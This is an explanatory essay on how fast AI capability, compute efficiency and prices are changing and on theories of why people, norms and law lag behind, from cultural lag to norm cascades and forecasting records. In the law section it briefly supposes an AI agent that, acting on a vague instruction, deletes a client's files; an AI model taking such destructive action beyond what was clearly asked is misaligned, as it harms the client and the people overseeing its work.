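To find k, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in methods. Meta trained each family of Llama models with the same recipe at several sizes. The researchers plotted score against compute within each of three families and averaged the slopes, which gave a k of 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points to a model's score. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 0.56 points more than GPT-4.5.

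With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model by subtracting the part of its score that compute explains. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

This sixfold figure is very uncertain, mostly because k is. The Llama 2 family alone gives fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. With statistical error, the range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to leave it out. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, they got about ninefold.

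A deeper problem with any single yearly figure is that some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a technique might save about 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. The equation above can't capture this because it assumes that k is constant, and Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test it. A university group training small models may have seen much less than a sixfold gain.

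### How the gains multiply

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^25 operations. A year later it trains another with five times the compute, using methods that need one-sixth as many operations for the same performance. Matching the new model with the old methods would take 5 × 6 = 30 times the original compute, or 3 × 10^26 operations. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, that adds 0.168 × ln 30 ≈ 0.57 points, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Two years at these rates would raise the factor from 30 to 900.

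If the developer instead kept its compute at 10^25 operations, better methods alone would add 0.30 points, a little over half the full gain. It could also reach last year's capability with a sixth of the compute, which is one reason small, cheap models soon match last year's best.

The 0.57 points in this example are close to the 0.55 points a year by which frontier models improved in the data. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho and colleagues calculated the contribution of better methods as whatever improvement compute didn't explain. Their range for algorithmic progress is also wide, from a factor of 1 to 50 a year, so the combined yearly factor could be anywhere from 5 to 250.

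### Anthropic's figures on compute and loss

These estimates depend on knowing how much compute each model used, and most developers keep that secret. But in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. He credits algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capability, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

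For comparison, Epoch AI had estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier therefore used less than a fifth as much compute.

Readers soon argued about what the statement covers. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification from social media that the total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. backslashN also worries about plans to control AI by limiting compute, since frontier capability seems to need less of it than the plans' designers assumed. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only "most" models, so Claude Mythos and Claude Fable could have used more than 10^26 operations. That seems right, so the statement may not apply to Anthropic's best models.

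It doesn't refute the fivefold trend in training compute either, because that trend follows the top five models, and many Claude models may not be among them. But it affects estimates of algorithmic progress. Suppose outsiders credit a model with 3 × 10^26 operations when it used 10^26. They will attribute too much of its score to compute and underestimate the improvement in methods since some earlier model by a factor of three. So if public estimates for recent models are too high, methods have probably been improving faster than those estimates imply.

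Kaplan also published the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss. A month earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's trend and proposed using loss to help pace AI development. Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts the next token of a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss for that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a lot of text. They often convert the average to "perplexity", which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always gave the correct token a one in eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, the same as guessing at random among eight tokens.

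At both companies, loss has fallen steadily as models have improved, but researchers measure it before reinforcement learning. Two models can finish pretraining with nearly the same loss and still score far apart on a capability index because one had more or better training afterwards. Much of the advantage of reasoning models comes from that later training, so loss is a poor guide to the improvements that users have noticed most since 2024.

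### The falling price of a fixed level of capability

The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen even faster than compute has grown. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. On average, that price fell 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. The yearly factor was 16 to 19 for mathematics and 7 to 10 for games.

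One of their examples is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In early 2025, reaching that score with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question with GPT-5.6 Luna. If Ruth's office had wanted answers to 100,000 questions of this difficulty, the bill would have fallen from about $30,000 to about $40.

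The price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold per year. Two years later the rate is 4.7-fold per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up.

A more conventional price index gives a much smaller number. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied list prices per token between January 2025 and July 2026. AI prices fell only about 7% a year when measured by tracking the same product from month to month, as statistical agencies often do. This method misses gains in capability, because a new model tends to launch at a similar price to the one it surpasses. If a $10 model is replaced by a $10 model that is twice as capable, the measured price stays the same, but a unit of capability costs half as much. After adjusting for capability,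 Zhu found a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

A 13-fold drop is a fall of 92% a year, so the two results are far apart, but they describe different buyers. Roodman and Bye's result applies to a buyer who needs a fixed standard of work and switches to the cheapest model that meets it. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including people who pay for the best model available, and the average list price rose by about 7% a year. Zhu also found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but had little data on this and reports being unable to test Epoch AI's result.

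Zhu checked for leaked test questions and found signs that six of the benchmarks anchoring the capability scale had leaked into training data. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of models, but it cut the estimated price decline by half or more in one version of the calculation. An index can therefore rank models correctly even if the distances between them are wrong. Claims about how many index points AI gains in a year also rely on those distances, so the same caution should apply to them.

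List prices may also make the technology look cheaper than it is. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors may be subsidizing part of the price decline. Another commenter, Mira, argued that the cost of finished work includes retries, checks and the person who signs it off.

In Ruth's office, that last cost would be much larger than the others. Suppose the qualified employee whose review the Georgia policy requires spends two minutes on each answer, at a cost of $1. The total cost of an answer then falls from $1.30 at the early 2025 price to $1.00 at the later one, so the office saves only 23% even though the AI has become more than 700 times cheaper. Further price cuts will make almost no difference until somebody changes the review rule or finds a quicker way to comply with it.

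### Release dates and retirement notices

Release dates show roughly how often the best available model changes. The table lists some of the models that have led Epoch AI's index. Those up to September 2024 led among models without extended reasoning.

| Released | Model | Developer | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 |
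| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (new version) | OpenAI | 127.6 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 |
| 24 September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (new version) | Google DeepMind | 132.7 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 154.0 |
| By 11 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |

GPT-4 kept its lead for almost a year. After that, a new model took the lead every five or six weeks until June 2024. The first, Claude 3 Opus, raised the record by only 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in the scores, so someone who ignored it missed little in general capability. Counting releases is therefore a poor way to measure progress. The 20-point difference between late 2025 and late 2026 matters much more than the number of models released in between.

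Releases from a single company have also come close together. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet 112 days after Claude 3 Opus. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months and was clearly better at practical agentic work. Claude Mythos Preview arrived two months later, and Claude Fable 5 about two months after that.

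Developers retire old models on a similar schedule. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was available for a year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 21 months after its release, with at most six weeks' notice, to the dismay of some users. GPT-5.1 was available there for at most seven months.

Institutions that approve software one version at a time can't easily keep up with model releases and retirements. Suppose an office spends the first six months of a model's twelve months on sale testing and approving it. With Anthropic's minimum of 60 days' notice, staff could use the model for four months before its retirement was announced, and for two more while the office hurried to approve a successor. Approving a product such as ChatGPT, rather than a specific model, avoids the repeated paperwork, but the product keeps changing after it is approved.

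### From chat to agents, under the same names

Changes in how people use models can matter as much as changes in the models themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own use has changed. From 2023 to 2025, staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and pasted the output into their editors. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files. Agents now also run the code and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, although the amount of code is a weak measure of what the code achieves.

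OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has also grown steeply, recently doubling about every month when valued at the prices outside customers pay (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). No measure of capability has grown nearly that fast. Adoption can jump once a tool becomes good enough for a job, and these researchers are very unlike typical users.

Most people see no on-screen announcement of such a change. Ruth's free ChatGPT account has switched models at least twice since she last logged in, but the product is still called ChatGPT. A model's name can also cover more than one model. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an improved version under the same name in October. Ho and colleagues scored them at 1.81 and 1.97, a difference equal to about three and a half months of progress at the frontier. Two colleagues who disagreed that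 autumn about how good Claude 3.5 Sonnet was might each have been right about a different version.

A model's performance can also depend on its settings. The GPT-5 score that Ho and colleagues report is for the "high" setting, which lets the model reason for longer before it answers. A person who uses the same model on a faster setting, or without tools, may get noticeably worse results than that score suggests. Businesses that build software on a model can often request a particular dated version until the developer retires it. Chat users usually have to take whatever version the company is serving that day, which makes it hard to know which version an old impression was based on.

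### Internal models and public ones

Developers have better models than the ones they sell. Some are still in testing, and others are finished but restricted, as Claude Mythos Preview was. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

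Outsiders can test a public model, look up its price and estimate how many chips the industry has bought. For internal models, they mostly depend on what the company chooses to disclose. In *My picture of the present in AI*, for instance, the claim that the best internal models can handle longer tasks than public ones is only an expectation, and the claim that better methods account for 60% to 80% of AI progress is a guess.

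A company may explain a jump in its models' capability without publishing the evidence. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump at Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's account of the cause. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and ruled out significant help from AI. It acknowledged that this was the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave more detail to outside reviewers, but nobody else can check the explanation.

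Changes in the delay before release can also distort the apparent speed of progress. If a company always waits four months, its public models improve at the same rate as its internal ones, four months behind. If time horizons double every four months, its best internal model will then have about twice the time horizon of its best public one. But if the wait shrinks from six months to two over the course of a year, customers will see sixteen months of improvement in twelve, and progress will seem to speed up by a third even though the laboratory's rate of progress hasn't changed. If the wait grows from two months to six, they will see only eight months of improvement and may conclude that AI is slowing down.

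## Theories of why expectations and norms lag and how they catch up

Someone who learns about AI at a steady rate can still be more wrong about it each year if AI changes faster than they learn. But that gap doesn't explain why people and institutions are slow to adjust. Sociologists, lawyers and economists have studied that question since the 1920s, mostly with older technologies in mind, and their theories lead to different predictions about AI.

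### What a year's delay costs

When capability doubles every d months, a belief about it that is L months old understates it by a factor of 2^(L/d). If L is 12 months and the doubling time is seven months, roughly METR's original estimate for software tasks, the factor is 2^(12/7), or 3.3. With a doubling time of 129 days, close to METR's newer estimate for models released since 2023, it is 2^(365/129), or 7.1. If someone's year-old belief is that AI can handle a one-hour task, current models can handle a three-hour task in the first case and a seven-hour task in the second.

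At the faster pace, beliefs would have to be no more than about seven months old to keep the error down to 3.3. A yearly training course that was barely adequate at the old pace would have to run every seven months to do as well.

### A simple model of catching up

Most people do learn something as time passes. Suppose that each month they close a fixed share k of the gap between what they believe and the truth. It's convenient to measure the gap G in doublings, so that a gap of two doublings means an estimate four times too low. Meanwhile the technology adds 1/d doublings a month. Then

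G(next month) = (1 − k) × G(this month) + 1/d.

The gap stops changing once people learn as much in a month as the technology adds, which happens when

G = 1 / (k × d).

If people close 10% of the gap each month and capability doubles every seven months, the gap, G, settles at 1.43 doublings, and their estimates are too low by a factor of 2.7. If the doubling time falls to 129 days and people learn at the same rate, G settles at 2.36 doublings, and their estimates are too low by a factor of 5.1, nearly twice as much as before.

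| Share of gap closed each month | Lag in time | Error with 7-month doubling | Error with 129-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 months | 7.2 times too low | 26 times too low |
| 10% | 10 months | 2.7 times too low | 5.1 times too low |
| 20% | 5 months | 1.6 times too low | 2.3 times too low |

The lag in time depends only on how fast people learn. A researcher who found the public ten months behind in both 2024 and 2026 might conclude that nothing had got worse, although the public's estimates had become much less accurate. The error also grows gradually. If people close 10% of the gap each month, it rises from 2.7 to about 4.3 in the first year after the pace changes. To prevent this increase, they would have to start closing about 16.5% of the gap each month.

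Faster progress also makes the error larger when people update their estimates in hours rather than doublings. Someone who believes AI can do two-hour tasks, when it can do ten-hour ones, might close a tenth of the gap and revise their estimate to 2.8 hours. With repeated updating this way, the error settles at a factor of about 2.0 with the slower doubling time and 2.8 with the faster one.

The model's least realistic assumption is that everyone relies only on past evidence. Some people expect improvement and raise their estimates before they see it. If they expect e doublings a month, the gap settles at (1/d − e)/k, so even a slow learner who has the trend right ends up with no gap. But if progress stopped and this person went on expecting a doubling every seven months, with k at 10%, their estimate would end up 2.7 times too high. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth, so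 many who do look ahead will expect too little improvement.

The model also assumes that people can see the true level, but they usually see only a handful of good and bad answers. It treats learning as smooth, but Ruth learns nothing in months when she doesn't open the program, and an office that reviews its AI policy every three years learns all at once. It also treats errors of the same size as equally bad.

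Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, give a reason to doubt that last assumption. They model a worker with limited time who decides how much effort to put into each AI-assisted project. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly puts less effort into each project and completes more projects successfully. A worker who underrates the AI puts too much effort into each project, so results still improve, but more slowly. A worker who overrates it cuts effort too soon, and over some range a better AI makes total results worse. Underrating the AI can even raise the employer's profit, because the worker takes on fewer projects and spends less on AI. This is a mathematical result, and real offices may behave differently, but it shows why a manager might reasonably prefer staff whose expectations lag a year behind AI's abilities to staff who expect too much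 of it.

### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced "cultural lag" in a 1922 book. He divided a society's inheritance into material culture, such as machines and buildings, and non-material culture, such as customs, beliefs and laws. He used the term "adaptive culture" for the part of non-material culture that exists to help people deal with material conditions. Material conditions often change first, and the old adaptive culture stays in place for a while even though it fits the new conditions less well.

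One of Ogburn's examples is American forestry. Early settlers had more trees than they could use and needed farmland, so cutting and burning the forest made sense. As the population and industry grew, the forests shrank, but people went on cutting in the same way. He dated the conservation policy from about 1904 and thought it should have begun in the late nineteenth century, a lag of at least 25 years.

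Ogburn's main case was industrial accidents. Simple hand tools had seldom maimed anyone, and an injured worker had to sue the employer for compensation. By 1913, according to an estimate he cites, industrial accidents were killing about 25,000 people a year in the United States. Lawsuits in Ohio lasted more than a year on average, and legal costs took between 10% and 50% of the awards. The states eventually passed compensation laws that made payment almost automatic. Ogburn noted that campaigns to prevent accidents began at almost the same time, presumably because accidents now cost employers money.

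So institutions may catch up by building something new when amending the old rule isn't enough. Allport's *Social Change*, a 1924 review of the book, lists compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws among the later remedies for what industrial work had done to families. For AI, this suggests that adding the word "agent" to Ruth's office policy may not do much. An office whose staff can't read several hundred changes a week might need a different way to assign responsibility for them, like the one the compensation laws created for accidents.

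Ogburn also expected lags to pile up. Inventions build on earlier inventions, so material culture changes ever faster, and a society may have to start a new adjustment before it has finished the last. He thought society might eventually catch up all at once, in something like a revolution. If the same holds for AI, an institution will often be behind on several generations of the technology at the same time. A school might still be arguing about essays written by chatbots when students begin using agents to complete whole courses.

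Critics had a good objection to the idea of cultural lag. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's reception, describes how it let social scientists look impartial while they took sides on social questions. In the forestry example, anyone can look up when conservation began, but the lag starts when Americans *should* have begun conserving, and a timber company would have picked a different date. Ogburn admitted that both dates were hard to determine.

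Part of the idea still holds despite the objection. Norm lag, measured from the technology that a rule's wording fits, is a matter of fact, separate from whether anyone ought to change the rule. Ogburn also allowed that a society with enough planning and foresight could adapt before the material change arrived, so his order of events was not a universal law.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought societies lacked foresight. He stated his dilemma in 1980, and Genus and Stirling (2018) quote it in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, society could still change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow". This is largely due to entrenchment, as other technologies and ways of working come to depend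 on the first one.

If Collingridge was right, early AI rules will tend to aim at the wrong harms. Some evidence supports this. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that the harm done by overly agreeable chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many had predicted hadn't happened by then.

Fast progress makes the dilemma worse in two ways. It leaves less time between a harm becoming visible and people coming to rely on the product, and much of the evidence about harm concerns models that are no longer on sale. However, the models themselves are unusually easy to replace. A company can withdraw one with two months' notice, which would be impossible with a motorway. People's habits around a model are harder to change, as OpenAI found when it removed GPT-4o and had to bring it back for a time.

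Collingridge went on to describe ways out of the dilemma, in which it seems always either too early or too late to act, but Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite it seldom read that far. Since nobody can predict the harms, he argued, a society should choose technologies and policies that it can correct cheaply after a mistake. It should keep several options open and prefer many small units to a few large ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Experience with similar decisions can also help people avoid big mistakes, even when they know little about the new technology.

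Frontier AI seems to do poorly by that standard, because a few developers train the leading models, at enormous cost, in very large data centres. An office can still follow the advice on its own scale, for example by keeping a way to do the work without AI and not tying its records to one company's agent. Genus and Stirling caution that the literature building on Collingridge tends to contain little about power. The companies that gain from an entrenched technology usually have more influence over its future than the people it harms.

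### The pacing problem in law

*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) sets out the legal version of the argument, known as the pacing problem. Legislators and regulators write rules for a technology as it exists at the time, and the technology then changes until the rules no longer fit it. Lawmaking has meanwhile become slower. American agencies must produce more analysis than they once did to defend a new regulation in court, and legislatures often take up a subject only after a scandal or disaster, then leave it alone for years.

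The Delaney Clause shows that a law can stay in force for decades after its scientific basis has gone. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists then thought such substances were rare, but they soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that nearly all food contained traces of these chemicals. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts held them to the law's wording. Congress did not change the law until 1996.

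A faster process wouldn't help much with a rule written as if conditions will never change. In 1990 Congress attached a series of escalating penalties to the ozone standard then in force, although the same law required regulators to review that standard every five years. When they changed it in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense.

An agency might spend two years writing a rule for AI agents that can do one-hour tasks. By the time the rule takes effect, the agents could do 11-hour tasks if the length of task they can do doubles every seven months, or 51-hour tasks if it doubles every 129 days. The rule would already be out of date if it depended on task length, for instance by requiring a person to check the work every hour, but a rule against sharing medical records would be unaffected.

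Much of the evidence for the pacing problem consists of striking cases and quotations from worried experts, who are more likely to remember the laws that failed than the ones that worked. Slow legal change also has benefits, because people need to know what the law will be next year and an early rule can lock in a bad technical choice. Law can even get ahead of the science, as it did when American juries had to decide whether silicone breast implants were safe before researchers had produced adequate data.

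Those who take the problem seriously reply that legislators can plan for what they don't know when they write a law. A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Scheduled reviews also prompt reconsideration, and a specialised body can adjust the details without new legislation. These remedies have drawbacks. Legislators often renew expiring laws without much thought. California reviewed its 1990 requirement for zero-emission cars every two years, which let it adapt the requirement to what manufacturers could do, but the reviews also brought repeated delays and gave manufacturers a reason to hold out for the next review.

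### Why a better tool takes years to pay off

Economists and sociologists who study diffusion, the spread of a new technology, start with how users decide to adopt it. In 1962 the sociologist Everett Rogers argued that people adopt a new tool faster when it is clearly better than the old one, fits their habits, is simple, is easy to try, and visibly works for others. A few people adopt early, many follow once they have seen it work, and the rest adopt late, so the share of people who have adopted the tool follows an S-shaped curve over time.

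A chatbot is very easy to try, but its successes are hard to see, because an invented reference resembles a real one and a colleague may hide that AI wrote a good memo. Rogers's theory therefore predicts that people will try chatbots quickly but come to rely on them much more slowly. Ruth's single afternoon with ChatGPT fits this prediction.

Even a convinced user may have to change many other things before benefiting from a new tool. The economic historian Paul David made this argument in 1990 using the example of the dynamo, or electric generator. Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and about half by 1920. Steam-powered factories had one big engine turning long shafts, with belts running down to the machines. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric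 motor and gained rather little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and no longer needed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build on one floor, but that required new buildings and newly trained managers, and owners didn't want to scrap factories that still ran.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned the idea into a prediction about statistics, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers producing 100 units. It takes ten workers off production for a year to redesign the work around AI, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, because the redesign isn't counted as output. If output then rises to 120 with all 100 workers back in production, measured productivity overstates the improvement, because it leaves out the earlier investment. An early dip is therefore compatible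 with large later gains, but it is equally compatible with a technology that never raises productivity, so the dip alone is not evidence that a rise will follow.

AI needs no new building, and anyone with a browser can use it within a minute, which is one reason to expect a shorter delay than David described. But Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. Developers can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but we can't infer from that who uses it, for how long, or for what. In their guide, they note that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its reasoning models on a given day almost a year after release. Agents are a stronger reason to expect a shorter delay. If they can rewrite procedures and retrain staff, some of the delay will shrink, though they can't shorten a union negotiation or the years a patient has to be followed in a drug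 trial.

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton skipped these steps in a 2016 forecast, when he said that people should stop training radiologists. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction.

### How norms hold, and how they tip

Ruth might become convinced tomorrow that AI is useful and still not use it openly. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's 2006 account of social norms, people follow a norm when they expect most others to follow it and believe most others think they ought to. A private change of mind affects neither of these beliefs. If everybody in the office thinks AI is acceptable but assumes that colleagues disapprove, everybody keeps quiet and takes the others' silence as confirmation. Psychologists call this pluralistic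 ignorance. The secret AI use in the vendor's survey of offices is roughly what we would expect to see if this were happening.

A norm can last for years after most people have stopped believing in it, then collapse in weeks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these collapses "norm cascades" in 1996. One person breaks the norm in public and isn't punished, which makes it a little easier for the next person to do the same.

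In a version of a model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, a small change in one person's willingness to speak up can determine whether a whole group does. Ten people work in an office. The first will admit to using AI even if nobody else does, the second will do so once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first speaks up, and the rest follow one by one. If the second person were slightly more nervous and also waited for two colleagues, the first would speak up and nobody would follow. People would wait for an average of 4.5 colleagues in the first office and 4.6 in the second, but a visitor would hear all ten people admit to using AI in the first and only one in the second.

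Two similar universities or law firms may therefore end up with opposite customs, and neither custom reliably shows what their staff privately think. Formal rules matter partly because they are announced to everyone. When a manager permits a use of AI, each employee learns that the others now know it is acceptable.

Cascade theories are hard to test because nobody can observe people's thresholds beforehand. A norm's collapse can be attributed to a cascade and its survival to high thresholds, so the theories fit either outcome. Bicchieri's account can be tested by telling staff how many of their colleagues use AI and how many object. This should change behaviour in an office with pluralistic ignorance, but change little in one where people sincerely object. A cascade can also turn people against AI, for instance after one employee's humiliating mistake becomes public. Cascade theories predict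 sudden change, but not whether the new norm will be better.

### Caution, danger, or less of a lag than it seems

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the best-known case that slow adjustment is ordinary and mostly healthy. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have very large effects, but over decades. They separate the invention of new methods, innovation in products, and the diffusion of those products, each with its own limit on speed. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a legal scholarship journal, training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because AI does most of its good and harm once people use it, society has many chances to intervene along the way and needn't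 worry so much about how fast models improve.

On this view, the doubling-time arithmetic measures the wrong thing. Ruth may be wrong about the frontier by a factor of 35, but AI's effect on her office depends on what the office does with it. Lee Vinsel agrees from a historian's perspective in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), and finds people's adoption of AI so ordinary that it is boring.

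The argument has changed somewhat since 2025. In July, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" a break such as recursive self-improvement occurs, and denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, wrote that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". They still regard institutions as the main brake on AI's effects and as a source of stability, and think that slowing things down can provide useful time. But they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example, and they ask whether clinical trials that hold up a cure could be faster.

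That brings them closer to those who consider the lag a problem, but it also leaves a tension in their position. In their 2025 guide, they said the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the obstacles lie outside the technology, though they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. The 2026 keynote makes self-improvement an explicit exception. METR's finding that AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic makes the exception more pressing, although speeding up one laboratory is still far from transforming the economy. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, and report that expert reviewers rejected the papers their test agents produced.

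Other critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual effect on the economy wouldn't show that AI is the same kind of thing as electricity, and disputes the claim that people can keep control of it without technical breakthroughs. It nevertheless says some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk given in a series on AI in education, objects to the word "normal". Her title points to refusal, which theories of lag easily miss. A teacher who has looked at the current models and decided against them isn't behind, and counting that teacher as a late adopter assumes that he or she should eventually use them.

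People who see the lag as a danger can accept nearly all of the diffusion argument and still reject its conclusion, because some harms don't require widespread adoption. Office productivity depends on how millions of people work, but a serious cyberattack may need only one group with a capable model, and it can happen while most offices still use AI for minor tasks such as editing memos. That sort of risk grows as fast as the best model available to a bad actor improves, so the arithmetic applies in full. The same is true of AI used inside the companies that develop it, where there are few of the usual obstacles to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whoever has the model. That is a sensible aim, but institutions have to build the defences, and they adapt at the pace the theories above describe. The disagreement is therefore partly about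 whether the most important harms grow with use, which makes caution look wise, or can come from a single use, which makes slow institutions look dangerous.

Law may also lag less than its critics suppose. In 1996 the American judge Frank Easterbrook mocked the idea of a special law of cyberspace by comparing it to a "law of the horse". Courts apply ordinary contract and injury law to cases about horse sales and kicks. Similarly, a company that defrauds its customers with a chatbot has still committed fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about doctors, who face malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation whether or not a law mentions language models. Counting only new AI statutes would therefore exaggerate the lag.

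General rules work less well when they depend on a fact that AI has changed. In 2007, the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses distinguished four problems: a new activity that no rule restrains, uncertainty about how an old rule applies, a rule that now covers too much or too little, and a rule that no longer serves a purpose. General rules mostly avoid the first problem but are prone to the second, because a court may need years to decide who is responsible when an AI agent, acting on a vague instruction, deletes a client's files. Negligence law also shares the weakness of Georgia's rule about qualified reviewers, because courts judge reasonable care partly by what careful professionals usually do.

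## Forecasts compared with what happened

A forecast with a date, a quantity and a rule for settling the outcome gives a cleaner measure of expectations than an opinion poll. For example, anyone will be able to check the forecast that a model will score 75% on a particular test by the end of 2030, whereas the belief that AI is improving quickly is too vague for any event to contradict. If a group's median date for some achievement is 2030 and it happens in 2026, the group's forecast was about four years too late.

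That error differs slightly from expectation lag. Ruth is wrong about what AI can do now, whereas a forecaster may know the current models well but misjudge how fast the next ones will arrive. Still, people with an outdated view of current AI also tend to expect future advances later than they come, and some of the misses below began that way. A single surprise is also weak evidence about a forecast stated as a probability, because events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

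### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurately forecasting world events. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025. The table uses figures from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI then achieved.

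| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 3 in 100,000. That overstates the forecasters' failure, because better language models make all four more likely. Even so, someone who gives the gold medal a 2.3% chance must give all four together at most 2.3%.

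The participants overestimated progress in green technology, so they weren't simply sceptical of new technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and experts' was 0.60 million.

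Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, though, they failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The institute partly attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. It also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so we can't use the tournament's results to decide whose fears about 2100 to trust.

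### A panel that answers again and again

The institute's next project was designed to follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a roughly monthly survey of 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that a fixed panel lets researchers tell whether the same person has changed their mind. The results still depend, as in an ordinary expert survey, on the wording, on who chooses to answer and on any number that respondents see first.

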